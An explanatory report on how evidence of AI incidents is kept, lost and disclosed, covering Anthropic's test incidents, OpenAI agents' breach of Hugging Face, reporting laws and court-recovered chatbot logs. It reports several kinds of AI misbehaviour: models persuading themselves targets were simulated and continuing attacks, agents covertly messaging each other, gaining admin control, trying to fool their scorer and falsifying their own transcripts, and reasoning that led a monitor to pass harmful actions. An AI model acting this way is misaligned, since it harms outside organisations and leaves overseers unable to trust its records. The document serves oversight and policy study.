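| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth incident | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| Earliest of the first three incidents | April | 24 July | 30 July |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

If Anthropic had kept the transcripts of these tests for only 30 days, its default limit for customers' conversations, the evidence for at least the January and April incidents would have been deleted before anyone looked for it.

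When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in July, it could reach only two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. By September it had notified all the affected parties. Nobody had detected these incidents before the search, so without the transcripts they would probably have stopped at the first of the six stages on the way to a public database.

The Philadelphia police had their own record of the tip. Their system received it at 11:27 p.m. and flagged it as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. Claude had left the name and contact fields blank, so the department had little chance of connecting the message with an AI company. The transcript revealed that connection 72 days later. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

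In its post of 31 August, Anthropic said that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations, in some cases as they ran, but had generally used software to review only a sample of the transcripts it kept. It didn't give the size of the sample. If it was 5%, an incident confined to one run had a 5% chance of being selected, and the incident spread over four runs had a chance of 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%, of having at least one run selected. The chance that the sample missed all six runs in the July report would have been about 74%. Selecting a transcript would have helped only if the software then detected the problem.

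The company has since added monitors that can stop a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also plans to publish reports on its models' behaviour more often. Both changes should make its record more complete, but they will make it harder to compare with those of earlier years.

### The contractor platforms

Another of Anthropic's systems had kept the transcripts but not the safety flags that should have gone with them. Outside contractors help Anthropic train Claude by holding conversations with it and rating its answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not cover conversations on the contractors' platforms.

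Anthropic disclosed the gap in its *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges during those eleven months. The Next Web explains that a setting intended only for internal use had disabled logging as well as blocking, so the system neither recorded flagged messages nor passed them on for review.

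On the *Vasa*, the empty gun carriages showed archaeologists what was missing. Anthropic still had its conversations, but nothing showed which ones deserved attention, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers from a model.

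Staff read the remaining 62 transcripts and 30 randomly chosen ones from the red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations contained information that could have both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the risk to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

A malicious contractor would also have been hardest to spot in red-teaming. The Next Web reports a footnote in which Anthropic accepted that someone planning to misuse its models could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer. If ten of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had come from such people, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Even reading every transcript might not have identified them, because a tester and a real attacker can type the same request,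 an example of what archaeologists call equifinality.

Anthropic's first risk report, in February, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. After the discovery, the company raised its rating of the risk that its models posed at that time from very low to low. It also now thinks that similar problems it doesn't know about are more likely to exist.

Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors had also misused the platforms by gaining access to models for purposes outside their assigned work. The route they used had stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

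### Questions about network logs

The transcripts of the security tests show the commands a model gave and the output it received. A network log would show which outside addresses the test machines contacted. It could have led staff to the batch of transcripts that Anthropic's agents missed in July, because any internet traffic from a supposedly sealed test would have been a reason to examine that test.

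US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic in a letter on 10 August whether anyone had collected such logs, who was responsible for reviewing them, and whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual traffic before 23 July. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the reply had not addressed these questions and set a deadline of 15 September for a full response.

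He also pressed the company on what the 141,006 runs covered and whether it could confirm that there had been only three incidents. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident a week later.

Anthropic had partly addressed the logs in its July report, where it said that neither company had known about the configuration error before the review and that both could have checked transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. This implies that some network logs existed, but it doesn't establish who held them, how long they lasted or whether anyone looked at them. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since given Casar these details.

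Casar had a further reason for wanting evidence other than transcripts. Early in its run, Mythos 5 correctly worked out that its planned action would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Casar doubted that a model's written reasoning could be enough to explain its behaviour when the model could argue itself out of a correct conclusion.

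### Withdrawing the first explanation

In July Anthropic had largely accepted the explanations in that written reasoning. The instructions for each test told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and Claude often called the real systems it found part of the exercise. The company concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the way people had set up the tests was more to blame than the models' own tendencies.

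By 31 August Anthropic no longer thought that operational problems were the whole explanation, and on 9 September it withdrew its original claim. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. It attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they had been willing to risk harm to finish a task.

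Researchers reached this view by taking the responses from contacted systems in the same transcripts and showing them, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of cases. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but earlier events in the run seem to have affected how it interpreted them.

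The researchers also changed the evidence the model saw and restarted it from chosen points in the transcript. When they gave it stronger signs of a real system before one important decision, it wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it still went ahead in around 45% of reruns, about as often as before. Its behaviour changed substantially only when a message stated outright that it was on the public internet. If the model had acted because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often.

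In another incident, the newest of the three models in the July report, an internal research model, stopped its attack after realising that the target was real. Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that more advanced models might behave better. When researchers later restarted the model from various points in its transcript, it usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Nobody can tell from a single transcript how likely its outcome was.

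Archaeologists can't do this kind of experiment, because they can't wreck the *Kennemerland* again at a different state of the tide to see where the cannon end up. Anthropic could do it because it had kept the models as well as the transcripts. An outsider with only the transcripts would have had much less to work with.

The new explanation is better supported than the old one, but it isn't certain. Mythos 5 gave different answers when researchers reworded their questions. Other AI models classified many of the results, and staff could not check every classification. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, and they had not yet studied the fourth incident as deeply as the others.

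A model's written reasoning can mislead software too. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation had led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. Any search that relies on AI to read transcripts could have the same weakness, including the second stage of the search through 481 million transcripts. That search did, however, find the Mythos 5 incident again.

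### METR's access and Anthropic's redactions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which chose what to search and what to publish. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight organisation Transluce, who welcomed the October disclosure but thought it showed the need for independent verification. Anthropic has released the transcript of one of the seven runs that made up the four incidents, the Mythos 5 run, so that others can analyse it. In July the company said it could not yet release the others because it needed to protect the affected organisations.

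METR should be able to see much more under an agreement that Anthropic announced on 9 September. It can examine transcripts from before and after the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

Anthropic found the missed batch while preparing transcripts for METR, so the arrangement improved the record before it was signed. Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended in early November. METR's home page features its investigation of the OpenAI incident and its other work on Anthropic, but no findings about these four incidents, so METR has probably not published them yet.

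Two other pieces of METR's work from that autumn show some of what outside reviewers can publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August risk report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report and did not examine the underlying evidence.

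METR had far greater access for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment for the work, which included interviewing around fifteen employees and studying internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use.

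METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, that it could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential information could help other AI developers move faster. The lightly sourced October review had no redactions, but reviewers who see little confidential material leave the company little to remove, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company has been.

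METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The same right applied to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. Readers still can't check the hidden evidence, but they know it exists and which conclusions rest on it. Divers who had previously seen the warships in the Java Sea learned something similar from the hollows there.

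The investigation of the four incidents may lead to fewer redactions, because transcripts of failed security tests would probably help a competitor less than data on computing power and research methods would. Anthropic would still have to protect the organisations that its models attacked.

The August risk report has a gap that is harder to assess. Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 compare a draft of the report with internal documents and messages, then published the resulting review. According to The Next Web, the review criticised the company for redacting all of one incident that was among the most informative about how well its models were aligned, when it could have published a less specific account. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. An editor of a public incident database could not describe what happened or check whether the database already included the incident.

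## The Hugging Face breach and the rules on reporting

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This breach prompted Anthropic's search. OpenAI staff had noticed related behaviour at least three times before the break-in, but OpenAI did not learn of its own part in the breach until a week after it ended.

### Warnings before the breach

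OpenAI meant its agents to work separately, many of them without internet access. During training, agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software to their machines. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent asked for a file missing from its task. In late May an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.

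A security monitor raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents generated so much traffic that the server failed. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They replaced the server, blocked the route they knew about and told the software's maker about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

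OpenAI therefore had plenty of evidence. The June responders had connected the message board with the right test, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. Of the six stages on the way to a public database, the warnings had passed detection and attribution but stopped at disclosure, which at this point only meant telling colleagues.

OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its companion post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have" instead of "could have".

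Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity in its own systems, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. The following day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the attack, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

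Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. The two companies made the connection because both had kept records and the same credentials appeared in each. They were also lucky, because the alert that started OpenAI's investigation would not have gone off if the agents had stopped on 13 July.

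### What happened to the deleted messages

Staff erased the first message board when they switched to a new server on 6 July. OpenAI's companion post describes the erasure as a side effect of the rebuild. The switch came before the attack on Hugging Face and two weeks before OpenAI understood what the messages had been leading up to.

The erased board was probably not the only copy. According to the technical report, staff took the old server offline on 5 July and "preserved its storage". The report also quotes the message of 12 May and gives times to the minute for several events on the old server, including an agent writing a file on 20 April. Investigators could have taken these details from the saved storage or from the transcripts of the agents involved. Either way, the content of some messages survived. The saved storage may well contain the whole board, but OpenAI has not stated whether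 it does.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the breach for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They received only one transcript from before the switch, in which an agent discovers the message board. For the rest of the time between 26 June and 6 July, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps.

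While the first board was in use, OpenAI trained the model that led the attack, so the early messages could help to show how the agents came to cooperate in this way. Replacing the server was still the right decision, because leaving it running would have been reckless. Archaeologists face a similar conflict because digging through a layer destroys it, so they record the layer first.

### Two reports on the same events

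OpenAI's technical report came out on the same day as the METR and Redwood report. The first has 37 pages and the second has 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

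| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main period | April to July | 7–13 July |
| Earlier warnings | Described | Mostly out of scope |
| Causes in training | Described, with charts | Out of scope |
| Model reasoning | No direct quotations | Up to 30 direct quotations, with others paraphrased |
| Who controlled the content | OpenAI | The reviewers, but OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information |

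OpenAI's technical report leaves out much of why the agents acted as they did. It explains the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents already had the answers but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. An editor coding the incident for a database might record a different cause depending on which report they read.

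The quoted reasoning also shows that some agents recognised a problem. In OpenAI's companion post, which has more than a dozen such quotations, one agent calls the attack "arguably unauthorized" and another refuses to take part. The version that the METR and Redwood team gave OpenAI included over 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to 30, citing intellectual property. The team paraphrased some of the others and marked where they were unsure of the meaning, but readers cannot check these paraphrases against the originals.

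Neither report gives an independent account of the missed warnings. OpenAI excluded its own response from the review, so the public has only the company's version of who knew what in May and June.

### Measuring how much the reviewers saw

Wijk and colleagues measured the completeness of their evidence, which nobody has managed to do for the public incident databases. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 280 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It also gave them 1.2 million entries from the second message board. Most were fragments of files, but about 63,000 were separate messages. The team could therefore use the board as a reference list, picking messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. The share they found would show how much of the activity the transcripts covered.

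The reviewers could trace only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack to a transcript in the first set. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and put coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, this time using a simple search for any agent that had used the board. Some were already in the first set, and the combined total was about 1,300.

The reviewers drew a new sample of 100 messages. For 93 of them, they found the exact action that had produced the message:

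completeness = messages traced to an action ÷ messages sampled = 93 ÷ 100 = 93%

With a sample of this size, the true figure could plausibly be between about 86% and 97%. They matched six more messages to agents in the set but did not find the action, often because part of the transcript was missing. They found no author for the last message.

On the third visit, the reviewers discovered from the larger set that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts to show different results from those their commands had produced. They found at least 96 such transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automatic scorer rather than people, but the reviewers could not rule out better-hidden cases. Until then, the main risk to AI transcripts in this history had been deletion, but an agent that can edit its own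 transcript can also leave a complete record that is wrong.

The reference list also had weaknesses. The agents communicated elsewhere too, although OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the server. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to alter it. The reviewers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they caught it making mistakes and describing other agents' conduct too charitably.

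### Four reporting duties

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that no general US law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has rules on leaks of personal data. In October 2026 the White House demanded disclosure, but US agencies' practices in this area remain voluntary.

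California, New York and the EU have gone further. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models (Article 55) and high-risk systems (Article 73).

| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services |
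| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most disruptive cases | National market surveillance authorities |

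SB 53 defines frontier models, the largest general-purpose models, by the amount of computing used to train them. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, either from a loss of control over a model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

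California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Their reading seems plausible, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The falsified transcripts come closest to the deception category, but the agents intended them for a scorer, and that category also requires evidence that catastrophic risk increased. The breach went unreported under SB 53 because of how the legislature defined a reportable incident, so stricter enforcement would not have helped.

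New York's shorter deadline would make no difference either if officials there read a similar definition the same way, because the deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

In the EU, by contrast, OpenAI notified the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Under the Act, a serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 sets a vague deadline for reporting, but a code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. For OpenAI, which made the connection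 on 20 July, the deadline would have been 25 July.

The Act may leave a gap for unreleased models, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Hugging Face breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and an internal research model, which caused most of the damage. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI might have been able to argue that it did not have to report the breach.

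Article 73 would not have applied, because neither model was a high-risk system such as software for hiring or credit scoring. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance treats the two duties separately. The fine for failing to report under Article 73 is up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

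### How long companies must keep logs

A duty to report an incident is of little use if the evidence is gone. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically (Article 12). Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period (Articles 19 and 26).

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before those dates.

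Keeping logs for six months would have been long enough for the Hugging Face investigation, which finished less than four months after the first message. But the rule would not have covered OpenAI's test models. It also applies to logs and does not clearly require anyone to keep full transcripts, where the reviewers found the agents' reasoning.

Article 73 also bars a provider from altering the system after a serious incident in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes, until it has informed the authorities. A similar rule for general-purpose models would have forced OpenAI to think about the message board before wiping it, but only if staff had recognised on 5 July that they were dealing with a serious incident. The code of practice has the same weakness. Under it, companies should keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years, but this only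 helps once someone has started gathering it.

### GovAI's proposals

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published seven recommendations on 18 September 2026. It wants governments to require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make plans to fix failures and share lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it, and for trials of a safe harbour, which would protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.

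Requiring reports of near misses would have made the biggest difference in this case. Agents had taken control of an internal server by 5 July without harming anyone outside the company. Under a 72-hour deadline like New York's, a report would have been due on 8 July, two days before an agent found the credentials that made the Hugging Face breach possible. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due on 20 July, when OpenAI worked out the connection anyway. The earlier report would have helped only if someone had read it quickly and asked why the agents were leaving messages for one another. Writing it, though, might have put the staff who knew about the message board in touch with the leaders who did not.

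The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, argues instead that not every anomaly, near miss or false alarm should trigger a formal report, and that voluntary sharing generally suits these milder events better. It is right that the volume of reports could be a problem. About 1,200 agents used the second message board, so a rule that treated each agent's misconduct as a separate near miss would have produced about 1,200 reports on one episode. Regulators could avoid this by counting episodes rather than agents and by naming a few clear triggers, such as an agent gaining administrator access or reaching the internet from a sealed test.

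Voluntary sharing would probably not have worked here. A company can share only what its staff recognise as important, and in June OpenAI's on-call team saw no reason even to stop the test. A legal duty to report specified kinds of event would leave less to staff judgement.

The proposal on data preservation also needs detail, as the METR and Redwood review shows. The transcripts had start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the reviewers had to reconstruct those times. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, sometimes because a machine had reset itself. When the reviewers asked for a broader set of data on 3 August, OpenAI said assembling it would take substantial time. A useful rule would list the transcripts, message stores and network logs that companies must keep, require a time for each action, and require companies to copy the records before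 any clean-up. It would also specify how quickly companies must be able to produce them.

Storing so much data creates a security risk, because transcripts of dangerous tests can contain working attacks that are worth stealing. This risk is easier to manage for tests than for customers' conversations, where privacy is also at stake.

Safe harbours respond to the legal fears that McGregor blamed for companies' silence. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, had already suggested them for this reason. The EU offers weaker reassurance. Reporting a serious incident does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. With a safe harbour, though, a company could use a report to escape responsibility for carelessness. Limiting the protection to regulators' fines, and leaving victims free to sue, would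 reduce that danger but leave much of the fear in place. A trial scheme, as GovAI suggests, seems the sensible way to find out how much protection companies need before they will report.

If these changes worked, reported incidents would rise sharply, and regulators would need to say in advance that this was the purpose.

### Confidential reports and public ones

The California Legislature exempted critical safety incident reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. According to CalMatters (2025), the copies they receive may be redacted. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report about the incidents reported to it. Because the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold, the yearly report could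 leave it out and still be accurate.

Supporters of confidentiality argue that companies will be more candid if competitors and opposing lawyers can't read what they write. The METR and Redwood review offers some evidence for this concern. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. A company's own staff surely feel more of this pressure than independent reviewers do.

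The other main argument against early reporting is security. An early report on the July outage would have described a flaw that other organisations using the same software had not yet fixed. OpenAI reported the flaw privately to the software's maker on 6 July, which was the responsible thing to do.

The security risk is a good reason to delay publication but a weaker one for permanent secrecy, because most of the risk has passed once the people affected have fixed the flaws. By 26 August, OpenAI itself had published a long, detailed account of the attack.

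The best argument for publication is that OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's search. A confidential report to an office in Sacramento would not have had that effect unless officials had passed on a warning. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies they had breached. Publication also lets people outside government use the information. The uses of incident data listed in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* include evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurance.

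The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a compromise. Companies would report incidents to a federal hub, only government agencies would see sensitive technical details, and the public would get a less detailed version. This seems better than either extreme, as long as the public version appears soon after each incident and gives the date, the developer, the type of system and the kind of harm. None of those facts would help an attacker or reveal how a company trains its models.

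Leaving out the developer's name would encourage some companies to report, but so few companies build frontier models that readers could often guess which one was involved. Omitting the name would also make it harder for database editors to tell whether a report and a news story described the same event, so they could record one breach twice.

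## Chat transcripts recovered by families, courts and users

OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to publish from their own transcripts. Other transcripts become public because someone outside the company has a reason to seek them, which makes their recovery as selective as salvage from a shipwreck. A parent may want to know why a child died, for example, or a newspaper may need evidence for a lawsuit.

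### The Raine family's evidence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. Futurism's *Don't Look Away* reports that he left no note and that his parents searched for clues. They found thousands of logs of his conversations with ChatGPT, according to *Into the Chatbot Abyss* (2025), an article linked to the case's entry in the AI Incident Database. In August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged their son and answered his questions about how to kill himself.

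Because the family had the conversations, their lawyers could count what was in them. Over about seven months, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, according to the complaint, as quoted by Tech Policy Press. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, an average of nearly two a day. PPC Land reports from the same complaint that 181 of these flags had confidence scores above 50% and 23 had scores above 90%. If OpenAI had alerted its staff only to scores above 90%, they would have seen roughly 6% of the flagged messages. The parents allege that no safeguard ended the conversations or directed Adam to human help.

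OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It said ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that a "full reading of his chat history" showed the chatbot had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said Adam had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before first using it. The case's progress since then is unclear.

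The two sides' numbers don't necessarily conflict. A reply that urges someone to ring a suicide helpline also mentions suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions may come from the same replies that OpenAI counts in its favour. Only someone who reads the conversations can tell a referral from encouragement, and the court still has to decide what caused his death.

### The chats that Suzanne Adams's estate lacks

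In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, aged 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 11 December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs. He thought, for example, that a printer in his home was a surveillance device and that his mother was monitoring him.

Some of these conversations are public because Soelberg included them in videos he posted on YouTube, as Feedbagel's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit Over ChatGPT's Role in Murder Case* notes. Fortune (2025) reports that the public chats contain no specific discussion of Soelberg killing himself or his mother. He may never have had such a conversation with ChatGPT, or he may have left it out. He chose what to show, and he may well have preferred exchanges in which the chatbot agreed with him.

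The full history could settle the question, but the estate says OpenAI has refused to provide it. OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement, according to Dataconomy's account of the complaint. Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide* reports, citing Ars Technica, that OpenAI has no clear policy for handling users' data after they die.

The Raines had their son's chats before they sued. The estate of Adams, whom Soelberg killed, needs Soelberg's chats from OpenAI, the company it is suing. The court could still order OpenAI to hand them over, so the gap in the record may be temporary.

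### What decides whether a family recovers a chat

A family can recover a conversation from an account only if the user did not delete it or hold it in a temporary chat. A relative must also be able to get into the phone or account, and think to look for chatbot conversations. If someone who lives alone dies and leaves a locked phone, the transcript may stay on a company's servers without anyone outside the company ever asking for it. People who are harmed but survive can open their own accounts, but many would rather not show strangers what they wrote.

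Lawyers then choose which transcripts to use. A chat history in which the chatbot repeatedly urged someone to get help would do little to support a lawsuit, and would probably stay private. Court files are therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots help people in crisis. They are also a poor guide to how often chatbots fail, because they contain only a handful of conversations, while Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were millions of poor responses in 2025.

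The number of transcripts in court may rise simply because more people sue. On 14 October 2026, eight US states announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states shared lawyers and that their complaints have long identical passages. Treating each complaint as a separate incident would count much of the same material eight times.

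### Chats kept by court order

Courts can also stop a company from deleting transcripts. The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI over the material it used to train its models, and they wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had chosen to delete. This obligation ended in September 2025.

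For about four months, a copyright dispute suspended one of the main ways AI transcripts are lost, because a court order required OpenAI to keep chats that users deleted. An unusually large number of surviving chats from that summer would therefore not show that people used ChatGPT more. Soelberg died while the order was in force, so OpenAI should have kept any chats he deleted in his last months. But the order was meant to preserve evidence for the newspapers, and it gave his mother's estate no right to see any chats.

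On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this put its users' privacy at risk. On 2 December, Wang refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). She held that OpenAI had not shown how users would be at risk, given that the logs were de-identified and covered by a protective order, which restricts how the parties may use evidence.

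Her answer seems reasonable for a dispute in which lawyers want to know whether ChatGPT reproduced newspaper articles. De-identification isn't perfect, though, because people tell chatbots about their jobs, illnesses and relatives, and those details can identify someone without a name. De-identification also makes the logs less useful for studying incidents, because a researcher who found a disturbing conversation couldn't find out what happened to the user afterwards.

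A random sample of 20 million chats could reveal a lot about how chatbots behave if researchers were allowed to use it. A failure that occurs once in a million chats would appear about 20 times. One that occurs once in 100 million would have only an 18% chance of appearing (1 − e^(−0.2)). Failures this rare could therefore be absent from the sample and still happen regularly on a service with billions of chats.

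The sample also leaves out temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. People probably delete their most private chats more often than others. If users deleted or hid 10% of ordinary chats and 40% of chats about self-harm, the sample would contain 90% of the ordinary chats and 60% of those about self-harm, so self-harm would look about a third less common than it is.

### What happens to chats when a company fails

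Retention periods depend on the company still existing to apply them. Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its users' conversations then became part of the assets it had available to sell.

The sale of Character.AI's assets covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The chats included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists and doctors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that the buyer would also get users' IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI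 had given to users it flagged. The archive could be unusually good evidence of how chatbots treat vulnerable people because Character.AI had both the conversations and the safety flags, while Anthropic's contractor platforms had kept the conversations but lost the flags.

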